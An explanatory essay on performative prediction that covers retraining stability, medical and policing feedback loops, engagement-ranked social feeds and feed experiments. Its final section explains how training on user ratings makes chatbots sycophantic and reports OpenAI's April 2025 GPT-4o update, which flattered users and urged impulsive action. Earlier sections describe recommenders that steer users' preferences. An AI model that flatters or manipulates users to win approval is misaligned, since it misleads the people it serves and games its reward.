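- **γ (strong convexity)** is the minimum curvature of the error around its lowest point. A high γ means a steep bowl, in which a small push doesn't move the lowest point far.

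If the parameters change by one unit, the data move by at most ε. This changes the slope of the error by at most εβ, which moves the best-fitting parameters by at most εβ/γ. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance to the stable model by εβ/γ or less. In the coin example, β and γ are both 2, so the ratio is ε, or 0.25, and each round removes three-quarters of the remaining distance.

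Perdomo and colleagues also construct cases in which retraining never settles because the ratio is 1 or more, the error is not smooth, or the error lacks this minimum curvature. These cases show that the theorem needs all its conditions, but retraining can still converge in a particular system that violates one. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that most research on convergence has assumed limited sensitivity. Designers can calculate β and γ from the error measure they choose, but ε depends on how people respond, which designers can't determine from a single set of records.

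Converging to a stable model doesn't guarantee that the model is good. Under similar conditions, its distance from an optimal model is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how much the error can change when a data point moves by one unit. The two models are therefore almost the same when people hardly respond to the model's predictions, but may be far apart when people respond strongly.

A stable model is much easier to recognise than an optimal one. To check for stability, the designer collects data while the model is in use, fits a new model, and checks whether the new one does any better on that data. To confirm that a model is optimal, the designer would have to know what data every other model would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a way to narrow the search if ε is known. After each launch, the designer calculates every candidate's error on the new data and allows for the largest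 shift that the candidate could cause. Some candidates would do too badly even with the most favourable shift, so the designer can reject them without trying them on anyone.

### Self-defeating and self-fulfilling predictions

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting could not work, because a forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered him in 1954. If the outcome stays within a fixed range and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast will come true even after everyone has heard it.

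A navigation app's predictions can change the traffic it is trying to predict. Suppose 2,000 drivers are leaving a concert, each in their own car, and the app predicts how long a shortcut will take. The shortcut takes 10 minutes when empty, plus a minute for every 100 cars. If the app predicts 10 minutes, everyone uses the shortcut and the trip takes 30 minutes. If it predicts 30 minutes, nobody uses it and the road stays clear. Between these extremes, the number of cars falls steadily as the predicted time rises. If the app predicts 20 minutes, 1,000 drivers use the shortcut and the trip takes 20 minutes, as predicted.

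A correct forecast exists, but retraining may not reach it. If the app predicts each concert's traffic from the last one, its predictions will alternate between 10 and 30 minutes forever, because εβ/γ is exactly 1. If half the drivers ignore the app, and 500 of these always take the shortcut, the predictions become 10, 25, 17.5 and 21.25 minutes. They gradually settle at the correct forecast of 20 because fewer drivers respond to them.

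The predictions of 10 and 30 minutes are both self-defeating, because people's response to them makes them wrong. The bank's prediction of default is self-fulfilling, because the response to it makes default more likely. Self-fulfilling predictions are harder to detect because they produce records that support them, whereas a self-defeating prediction leaves evidence of its error, such as drivers stuck in traffic that the app didn't predict.

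Performative prediction covers these drivers even though they are only trying to get home, not gaming anything. In this respect it is broader than Goodhart's law, and it also includes strategic classification as a special case. But it does not cover some Goodhart failures, such as choosing the highest of many noisy scores, which can disappoint designers even if the scoring affects no one.

### Medical models that stay accurate while patients do worse

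Doctors often use predictions to decide whom to treat, so a medical model can change the outcomes that researchers later use to check it. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and reserves treatment for patients with the best predicted survival, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who would have benefited.

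Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without treatment. The other half have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive with radiotherapy and 20% without it. Overall survival was 50% when the hospital treated everyone and is 40% under the new policy.

A common check on such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. In this example the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because withdrawing treatment has widened the gap between survivors and non-survivors.

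A helpful model can score worse once people act on its predictions. Suppose 30% of high-risk patients and 10% of low-risk patients would have a heart attack without treatment, and the two groups are the same size. Doctors use the model to give the high-risk patients a drug that halves their risk. The AUC then falls from 0.66 to 0.56, and a hospital that judged the model by its AUC might withdraw it even though it was preventing heart attacks.

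Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means for a model that divides patients into two groups, in a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one.

| Whom the hospital treats under the model | Earlier policy | If AUC rises, the change was | If AUC falls, the change was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
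| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

They recommend this table only for investigating models that hospitals have already deployed without a proper trial. In simulations, harmful models kept or improved their AUC even when treatment effects were moderate, and the increase sometimes exceeded 0.1. The work uses no patient data, so it doesn't show how often hospitals have deployed such models. It also leaves out more complicated cases, such as a hospital that previously treated only some patients.

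Another check is whether the model is calibrated, meaning that among patients to whom it gives a 40% chance of survival, 40% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because it either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment made no difference. In the radiotherapy example, a model that correctly predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumours would be wrong after deployment, since only 20% of those patients would survive. A calibration check would therefore detect the change. But calibration would also get worse in the heart-attack example, so the check can't distinguish harm from benefit without information about treatment.

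Retraining can make a harmful prediction permanent. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. A hospital doesn't offer ECMO to anyone with a predicted chance of survival below 10%. Its model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. When the hospital retrains the model on these outcomes, the predicted chance falls to 0%. The new model is performatively stable, meaning it perfectly fits the data its predictions produce and further retraining would leave it unchanged. Even if ECMO improves enough to save these patients, the hospital's records won't show the improvement, because these patients never receive ECMO.

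This loss of information matters even when the prediction was right. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* describes cases where the prediction changes only how the outcome comes about. For example, a patient who would have died even with full treatment might die after doctors withdraw it. The outcome is the same, but the doctors don't learn whether the treatment would have worked.

Balcarcel and colleagues also describe a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors respond with fluids and medication, the patient's blood pressure stays up, and the warning looks like a false alarm. If the hospital retrains the model on such cases without recording the treatment, it may learn that these patients are safe and stop warning about them.

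### Police patrols and school warnings

A forecast can also change which outcomes get recorded. *When Predictions Shape Reality* gives the example of a bank that has repayment data only for loans it approved. Predictive policing has a similar problem, because police record some crimes only where they patrol. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite work by Ensign and colleagues (2018) on the feedback loops that can follow.

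Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but by chance the records show 55 crimes in one and 45 in the other. Each week the police department sends its spare patrol to the district with more recorded crime, and the patrol records five crimes that nobody would otherwise have reported. After ten weeks the records show 105 crimes in the first district and 45 in the second. Every new entry is a real crime, and the forecast that the first district would have more recorded crime has come true.

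The department could instead divide the patrol's time in proportion to past records. The first district would then get 55% of the time and, on average, 55% of the new records. This prevents the runaway growth but never corrects the original error. Reports from residents would be a better check, because they depend less on where the patrol goes.

Patrols may also deter crime, as Perdomo and colleagues point out. A forecast that sends more police to an area could then reduce actual crime there while increasing recorded crime. For example, a patrol might prevent ten crimes and record five that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. To separate the two effects, researchers need to know where police went as well as what they recorded.

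An early-warning system in Wisconsin estimates which high-school students are likely to drop out, so that schools can help them stay in school. If the help works, fewer flagged students should drop out than the system predicted, making the predictions partly self-defeating. If the system remains highly accurate, its warnings may not be leading to useful help.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe how Perdomo and others tested for such an effect in a 2023 evaluation of the Wisconsin system. They treated the system's prediction as an extra input and checked whether it helped to explain graduation after accounting for the student's other characteristics. This method requires schools to have kept a record of the original predictions.

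Even with those records, the effect can be impossible to isolate. If a smooth formula turns each student's record into a risk score, students with the same record always get the same score, so researchers can't tell whether the record or the score affected the outcome. Random variation in the predictions would solve this problem. Sorting students into a few risk categories can also help, because two students with nearly identical records may fall on opposite sides of a boundary and receive different warnings.

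### Forecasts that depend on the response

Forecasting what will happen under each possible response can avoid some of these problems. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Policymakers impose social distancing if a forecaster gives more than a 50% chance of many infections. Infections are always low with distancing and always high without it, so a forecast above 50% leads to few infections and a forecast of 50% or less leads to many. No single number can be right, because the response changes abruptly at 50%, which violates the condition in the 1954 result.

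The forecaster can instead predict many infections without distancing and few with it. Policymakers choose distancing, infections stay low, and both parts of the forecast are correct. Climate scientists similarly predict temperatures under several emissions scenarios.

Conditioning a forecast on the response to it works if the forecast affects the outcome only through that response, and nothing else influences both the response and the outcome. These conditions can fail. For example, if people read the forecast and stay at home before the government acts, a forecast conditioned only on government policy will still change its own outcome. Similarly, a bank could account for the effect of the interest rate it chooses by predicting default at each rate, but *Dissecting Performative Prediction* points out that applicants may still change their finances to get a better prediction.

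In medicine, this approach means predicting a patient's outcome with and without a treatment. For patients with fast-growing tumours, the hospital would have seen a 40% chance of survival with radiotherapy and 20% without it. For the others, it would have seen 60% either way, and it could then have withdrawn treatment from them because they gained nothing from it. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such models ideally need data from randomised trials. A hospital that has always treated everyone has no records of what happens to untreated patients, and records from elsewhere may be misleading if doctors there chose whom to treat for reasons they didn't record.

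Conditional forecasts also create an incentive to lie, because only the forecast for the chosen response is ever tested. Suppose many infections are certain without distancing but have a 30% chance with it. If the forecaster reports this honestly, policymakers impose distancing, and the average squared error is 0.21. A dishonest forecaster could instead claim that the chance is 99% without distancing and 100% with it. This would persuade policymakers not to impose distancing, so many infections would follow, and the squared error would be only 0.0001.

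Boeken and colleagues prove that the usual scoring rules generally stop rewarding honesty when forecasts affect outcomes. One remedy is to reward the forecaster for how well things turn out for the decision-maker, with a suitably scaled bonus for accuracy. This requires measuring how well things turned out, which in health or education may itself need a proxy.

### Measuring the power to steer

A traffic forecast from a service with millions of users can change the routes people take across a city, while the same forecast from an unknown company may change nothing. *Performative Power* (2022) proposes a way to measure a firm's ability to change behaviour like this. Researchers choose a group of people, a kind of behaviour, and a set of changes that the firm could make to its algorithm. For each change, they ask how far people's behaviour would move on average. The firm's performative power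 is the largest of these averages.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that a firm with no performative power can't steer people, so it has to make the best predictions it can about them as they are. A firm with a lot of this power may be able to gain by changing people, as the bank did in the coin example. Competition can reduce this power. In one simple model, the power falls to zero as soon as two firms offer identical services, because people can leave a firm that makes unwelcome demands on them.

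Researchers can measure a lower limit on performative power by testing a single change, since the largest effect the firm could have must be at least as large as the effect of that change. *Performative Power* does this using an earlier study of search advertising. Showing an advert in the first position instead of the second produced 0.0048 more clicks per display, an increase of about 21% over the second position's usual rate.

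In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) ran an experiment on Google and Bing. They gave 85 volunteers a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results before the page appeared. Over five months it recorded 56,971 clicks, nearly all of them on Google. When the extension swapped the first two ordinary results, the click rate for Google's top choice fell from 43% to 24%. Moving that result down two places cut its clicks by more than half.

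Adverts and shopping boxes increased the effect. On searches that normally showed a shopping box, adverts, boxes and a one-place demotion together reduced clicks on the top result by 66%. Only about 3% of the recorded clicks came from such searches, so this figure is less certain. The volunteers, whom the researchers had recruited personally, may also not search as other people do. But the European Commission had reported a similar effect for a two-place drop in the United Kingdom, in an antitrust case over how Google displayed rival shopping services.

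Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use a hypothetical shopping site to show what this could mean for a competitor. Suppose 80% of the site's search visitors come from Google, and 70% of those arrive when the site ranks first or second. Based on the experiment, a cautious estimate is that Google could divert about 53% of those clicks. It could then influence about 30% of the site's search traffic.

The experiment also produced a real case of near-stability. Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average, so for a search engine that ranked results by clicks, the data would have supported almost any of the orders tested. Google's order did have some merit, because its top choice got more clicks in first place than the other results did there, but the researchers could learn this only by trying other orders.

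## What happens when a feed is ranked by engagement?

The Google experiment showed that people's clicks depend heavily on where a result appears. Social media feeds also learn from clicks, along with replies, watch time and return visits. Such records of use are called engagement, and most large platforms fill their feeds with the posts they predict will get the most of it. Engagement is a proxy for what people gain from the feed. Gilbert and colleagues note that Twitter's users presumably aim to share and read things that matter to them, not to maximise their time on the site.

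### From predictions to a score

A ranking system gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. For each post, a model trained on past behaviour predicts how likely this user is to like it, reply to it, report it and so on. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. After adjustments, such as one that stops a single author from filling the feed, the posts with the highest totals go to the top.

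*A Like Is Worth 0.5* is an independent reading of the code that X, formerly Twitter, published in 2026. It describes a model that makes about sixty predictions for each post. The table applies four of X's weights to two invented posts.

| Predicted action | Weight | Photo of a garden | Political insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% → 0.100 | 4% → 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% → 0.050 | 6% → 0.300 |
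| Each second of viewing | 0.004 | 10 seconds → 0.040 | 15 seconds → 0.060 |
| Report | −234 | 0% → 0 | 0.05% → −0.117 |
| Score | | 0.190 | 0.263 |

With a weight of 5 on replies, the insult ranks first. If X's staff cut that weight to 2, the photo would rank first, with a score of 0.160 against 0.083 for the insult. The order reverses at a weight of about 3.5, even though the posts and the user are the same.

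The formula applies these weights to the probability that this particular viewer will take each action, such as reporting the post, not to the number of reports or likes the post has received. Reports are so rare that they need a very large weight to affect the score at all. Some people divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

Platforms often change their weights. According to CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, the formula Twitter released in 2023 counted a like as half a retweet and a reply as 27 retweets. A reply therefore had 54 times the weight of a like, compared with ten times in the 2026 code.

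### Users who act on impulse and users who train the feed

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a company that wants to make its users happy but can see only their engagement. In the model, a user continues on impulse if the next post is tempting enough, and otherwise considers whether the session is worth continuing.

Suppose that a user, on reflection, values the first ten posts of an evening at 3 points each and every later post at −1 point, because of lost sleep. With the present feed, the user reads 15 posts, for a total value of 25. A more tempting feed gets the user to read 35 posts, which more than doubles engagement but reduces the total value to 5. If engineers make the feed even more tempting and the user reads 45 posts, the total value falls to −5. The user then deletes the app, and engagement drops to zero.

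In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people can spend long sessions on a feed and get little value from them, and engagement can grow steadily until people suddenly quit. The model also includes changes that are good for everyone. If the company finds better posts, engagement and value can rise together, so the company can't tell from engagement alone whether a feed is better or more tempting.

Replies on X may be a real case of people acting on impulse. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 US users in the autumn of 2024, comparing the values they reported in a questionnaire with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values, while posts the algorithm amplified tended to conflict with them. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait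 and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that replies made up only 6.8% of interactions. But people often replied to posts that clashed with their values, and the algorithm seemed to learn more from replies than from more common actions.

This study was observational, so it can't prove that angry replies caused the mismatch. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, gave the explanation some support by saying publicly that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of "ragebait", and that boosting replies on friends' posts fifteenfold had reduced the problem by an order of magnitude. The published code instead adds 15 to the usual weight of 5 for people who follow each other, which makes the weight four times as large. Bier's statement is the only evidence outsiders have for the size of the improvement.

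Other users deliberately train their feeds. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and told participants different things about how it chose songs. Those told that it mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as those told that it mainly used listening time. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they tried to influence recommendations on real platforms. Some ignored things they liked so they wouldn't see too much of the same.

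In *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023), Cen, Ilyas and Madry model users' strategic behaviour as a repeated game between a user and a platform. This behaviour can help the platform at first. For example, a user who enjoys a little celebrity gossip might skip it to keep their feed serious. They get a feed they like better and may use it more, but the platform's records now make it look as if they dislike gossip. If the platform changes its algorithm, the user will behave differently, and predictions based on the old records will be wrong. Cen and colleagues suggest that users who trust an algorithm have less reason to disguise their tastes, so a trustworthy platform may get better data.

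### Producers and Facebook's 2018 change

People who depend on a feed for their audience have a stronger reason to study the score. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that when X released an earlier version of its new code in January 2026, people immediately searched it for ways to get their posts seen. Designers expect this and try to limit it. X's code gives very short videos no credit for views, and helloai interprets this as a guard against gaming (*X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*).

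The best-documented case of producers responding to a ranking change involves Facebook. On 11 January 2018, the company began to favour posts from friends and family over those from publishers and brands, according to Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018). Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed at the time, described the aim as more connection with people and less "consuming media in isolation" in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* (2018).

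Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* reconstructs Facebook's reasoning from its public statements. Facebook's goal was to improve users' well-being. Research suggested that people feel better when they interact with friends than when they scroll passively, so Facebook chose "meaningful social interactions" as a proxy. It asked a panel of thousands of people what they had found most meaningful, built a model to predict such interactions, and added the predictions to the ranking score. Each step was reasonable, but Facebook published no evaluation of whether well-being improved.

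In the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported on internal documents that showed how some producers had reacted. Under the original scoring, a like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a substantial comment 30. A long argument under an insult could therefore earn a post as many points as a long conversation under a wedding photo. In a 2019 internal report, Facebook researchers described a Polish political party whose social media team estimated that its share of negative posts had risen from half to 80%, explicitly because of the change.

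The party was estimating its own conduct, and politicians have a reason to blame a platform for their tone. Its estimate is good evidence that some producers understood the new incentive and followed it, but it doesn't show how much the change altered Facebook's content overall. Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed, which is true but doesn't explain why the party changed its posts after 2018.

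The case fits Campbell's observation that using an indicator distorts the activity it monitors. Comments may have been a fair sign of meaningful conversation when nobody was trying to attract them, but once comments determined who got an audience, producers had a reason to provoke them.

### Gains from changing what users want

A feed can increase engagement by finding posts that suit its users, or by changing the users so that they are easier to engage. Suppose a user clicks on 50% of cooking videos and 30% of videos about political scandals, but after watching 20 scandal videos would become absorbed in the subject and click on 80% of scandal videos.

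| Videos shown | Clicks from cooking only | Clicks from scandals only |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 6 |
| 100 | 50 | 70 |

A system that maximises the next click will keep choosing cooking videos, but a reinforcement learner that maximises clicks over 100 videos will get more clicks by showing scandals. The reinforcement learner is steering people, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner contrast with learning about them as they are.

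Training a recommender to look only one step ahead may not remove its incentive to change users. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike simulated a recommender and added an outer process that compared several copies over time and kept the settings of the most successful ones. Although each copy was trained to make good predictions for the present moment, the stronger versions of this process improved their results by changing the simulated users. A company that tests several versions of its feed for months and keeps the most engaging one runs a similar process by hand.

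The remedy was to rotate the copies among different groups of users. A copy that changes one group's interests then moves to another group before it can benefit, so the outer process no longer favours it for making that change.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to estimate how a new recommender would change people's preferences before anyone uses it. The method uses records of past behaviour to train a model of how preferences change. Deciding which changes are acceptable is hard, because people's tastes change anyway and a good recommender may introduce them to something they come to love. One standard the paper uses is how preferences would have developed without interference from the recommender. In simulations, systems that optimised engagement over a long period pushed users towards preferences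 that were easier to satisfy. Penalising systems that moved preferences too far from this standard prevented the effect, and the systems still generated engagement.

Both papers rely on simulated users. They establish that a feed can have an incentive to change people's preferences, but not that a deployed feed has increased its engagement this way. In experiments with human participants, *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) found that a ranking combining personalisation with a reward for engagement made the audience more polarised than a neutral ranking did. These experiments are closer to a real feed than the simulations are, but they don't show that the increased polarisation led to more engagement.

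### An audit of Twitter's ranking

A feed may be full of angry posts because the ranking favors them or because the user follows angry people. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit designed to separate these causes. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 US Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the platform's algorithm had chosen for each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like them.

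The table compares the algorithm's choices with the most recent tweets. The unit is the standard deviation among the most recent tweets.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Author's hostility towards a political opponent's group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing political side | −0.17 |
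| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The algorithm therefore showed people more anger and hostility than they had chosen by following accounts. Users didn't want the political tweets it picked, but they slightly preferred its selection overall. The results were similar when Milli and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 instead of readers to judge the tweets' content.

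They also tested ranking Twitter timelines by stated preferences. They selected the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from the roughly twenty that person had rated. This timeline contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and partisan content than the algorithm's.

But hostility fell mostly because people removed attacks on their own side and other tweets from their opponents. Attacks on the opposing side remained about as common as before, and readers' feelings about that side did not differ significantly from those under Twitter's ranking. The researchers then changed the ranking to break ties between equally wanted tweets in favor of those without hostility. This greatly reduced hostile content without giving people more tweets from their own side.

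Ranking by stated preferences might work better with a larger pool of tweets. A platform can search thousands of tweets for polite ones from the other side, but these participants had only about twenty, half of them already selected by engagement. The audit also covers a single moment, so it may understate the algorithm's effect. If people had already learned to post what the algorithm rewards, the most recent tweets used for comparison would be angrier too.

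### Experiments on real feeds

The audit measured how people felt right after reading a tweet. Experiments that change a feed for days or months can test whether the effects last.

Early experiments that altered people's feeds mostly found no effect on their political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced participants' usual Facebook and Instagram feeds with chronological ones. Participants spent less time on the platforms and saw different political content, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change. Related experiments that removed reshared posts or reduced posts from like-minded sources also found no effect on polarisation.

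*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X in the summer before the 2024 election. A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. It moved these posts down the feed for some people and added more of them for others. Moving them down made people feel 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100, and adding more made people feel 2.5 degrees colder. People also felt less angry and sad while reading a feed with these posts moved down, though this effect had gone by the final survey. Neither change significantly affected how much people used X.

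*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such effects hold up over a longer period. It randomly assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives for about six months around the same election. One alternative favoured compassionate and well-reasoned posts, and another added news from reliable sources. On average, the alternatives reduced the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by about 1.5 degrees, and an index of polarisation by only 0.03 standard deviations. Well-being, news knowledge and support for partisan violence didn't change, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. The browser extension that changed the feeds worked only on desktop computers, so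 participants' phones still showed the normal feeds.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, offer an explanation for the lack of effects in Meta's experiments. In 2023 they paid 4,965 users of X to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic feed used X more, and their views on policy and current events became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. When people switched the other way, their views didn't change. Neither switch affected hostility between the parties.

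The difference may come from whom people follow. The algorithm promoted conservative activists, and some people who switched to it began to follow them. Those accounts would then have appeared in their chronological feeds too. If the same happens on other platforms, turning off an algorithm after years of use removes only part of its influence. However, people who originally chose the chronological feed may differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

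This is the best field evidence that a feed can change its users in a lasting way, but it doesn't show that X's system benefited from changing their politics. It also doesn't show that engagement ranking in general caused the conservative shift, since the owner's preferences may also shape what X promotes.

Researchers could build their own feed rankings on Bluesky. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment with 2,000 users around the 2024 election. An engagement-based feed showed about 37% more morally outraged and political content than a chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. A third ranking limited the influence of very frequent and extreme posters. It reduced toxic content, and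 after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement-based feed.

The engagement-based feed didn't significantly change what people posted, liked or shared. By contrast, *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* describes four studies of a simulated platform in which similar feeds led people to overestimate how often others post moral and emotional political content. People who overestimated this were more likely to say they intended to post such content themselves, though they may not act on that intention on a real account.

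Experiments have shown that engagement ranking can amplify hostile content and that changing a feed can shift some attitudes slightly. The claim that engagement ranking has made whole societies more hostile is an inference. The experiments changed what participants read, but most of the people who wrote the posts kept the same audience and incentives. If a platform changed its ranking for everyone, the people who write posts might adapt as the Polish party did. Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits from such a change partly for this reason, but nobody has measured them.

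### Engagement, surveys and return visits

Platforms have good reasons to use engagement, which is plentiful and often reflects real interest. A user who says they want documentaries but watches football every night probably does enjoy football. Economists have traditionally trusted choices more than survey answers, because people may say what they think they ought to want. In Twitter's own tests, people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based timeline, and even in Milli and colleagues' audit, users slightly preferred its tweets overall.

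Most critics want platforms to keep using engagement data but give more weight to what users say, for example by asking them whether a post was worth their time. According to Milli and colleagues, 18 experts from seven platforms agreed at a workshop that many companies already predict survey answers and use the predictions in ranking, and that this can keep more users coming back. The main obstacle is that few people answer surveys, so the predictions are less accurate than those for clicks. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead asked people to weight the values they wanted their feeds to reflect. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, the resulting feeds matched users' values and differed substantially from engagement-based ones.

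Surveying users doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Facebook's 2018 change began with a survey about meaningful interactions, but its scoring still rewarded arguments. Users' stated approval can also be misleading, which is a problem when developers train chatbots on user ratings.

Retention may be a better proxy than clicks because it is measured after users have had time to notice that they regret a session. Partnership on AI describes how YouTube reduced the reach of clickbait, videos whose titles promise more than they deliver. Watch time fell at first but recovered within months as people found more satisfying videos. Facebook also accepted a short-term loss when it changed how it promoted videos in late 2017. It estimated that the change had cut time on the platform by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day, but did not report whether that time later recovered.

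But people also come back to things that make them angry. Platforms test their rankings for retention, so Milli and colleagues had expected Twitter's algorithm to make readers happier and less angry. Readers felt somewhat happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious. Retention data also wouldn't reveal the problem for the user who reads 35 posts in an evening and gets only 5 points of value, because that user keeps coming back even though the shorter session was worth five times as much. To discover the loss, the company would have to ask the user about the whole evening, or try the less tempting feed and compare the answers.

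## What happens when a chatbot is trained on its users' approval?

A social media platform mostly has to infer what its users value from their clicks and replies, whereas a chatbot's developer can ask users to rate each answer. Ratings look like a better proxy for helpfulness than clicks, but people may rate an answer highly because it agrees with them. Sycophancy is agreement or praise from a model when the situation called for correction or qualification. A user who wants to quit their job tomorrow may give a thumbs-up to "trust your instincts" and a thumbs-down to a question about savings. They would rate both answers long before they could run out of money.

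### From ratings to a reward

A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it further to give answers that people want. In the usual method, paid raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers fit a reward model to many such choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

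The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Training can make a model almost always give the more agreeable answer, even when raters only mildly prefer it. Suppose raters choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. The reward model's scores for the two answers then differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. If the original model gives each kind of answer half the time, the fully trained model's odds of giving the agreeable one are e^(0.405/β) to 1, where β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. At β = 1, the model gives the agreeable answer 60% of the time, as the raters did. At β = 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, and it gives the agreeable answer 98% of the time.

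A thumbs-up is simpler, because the user rates one answer without seeing an alternative. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains why companies are interested in such ratings: they cost nothing, arrive continuously and can help tailor a chatbot to each person. When the raters are paid, a model generally has no information about the one who will judge its answer, so training can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. A conversation with a user, however, reveals much more about the person giving the rating.

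### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update combined changes to how OpenAI used feedback, memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. The update also added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

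Giving user ratings more weight can make a flattering answer outscore a frank one, even if the main signal doesn't change. Suppose the main signal scores the frank answer 1 point higher, while user ratings score the flattering answer 2 points higher. If user ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the frank answer leads by 0.4 points. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points.

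OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The explanation includes no experiment that removes one change at a time, so the thumbs-up reward may not have been the main cause. Memory of past conversations also seemed to make sycophancy worse in some cases.

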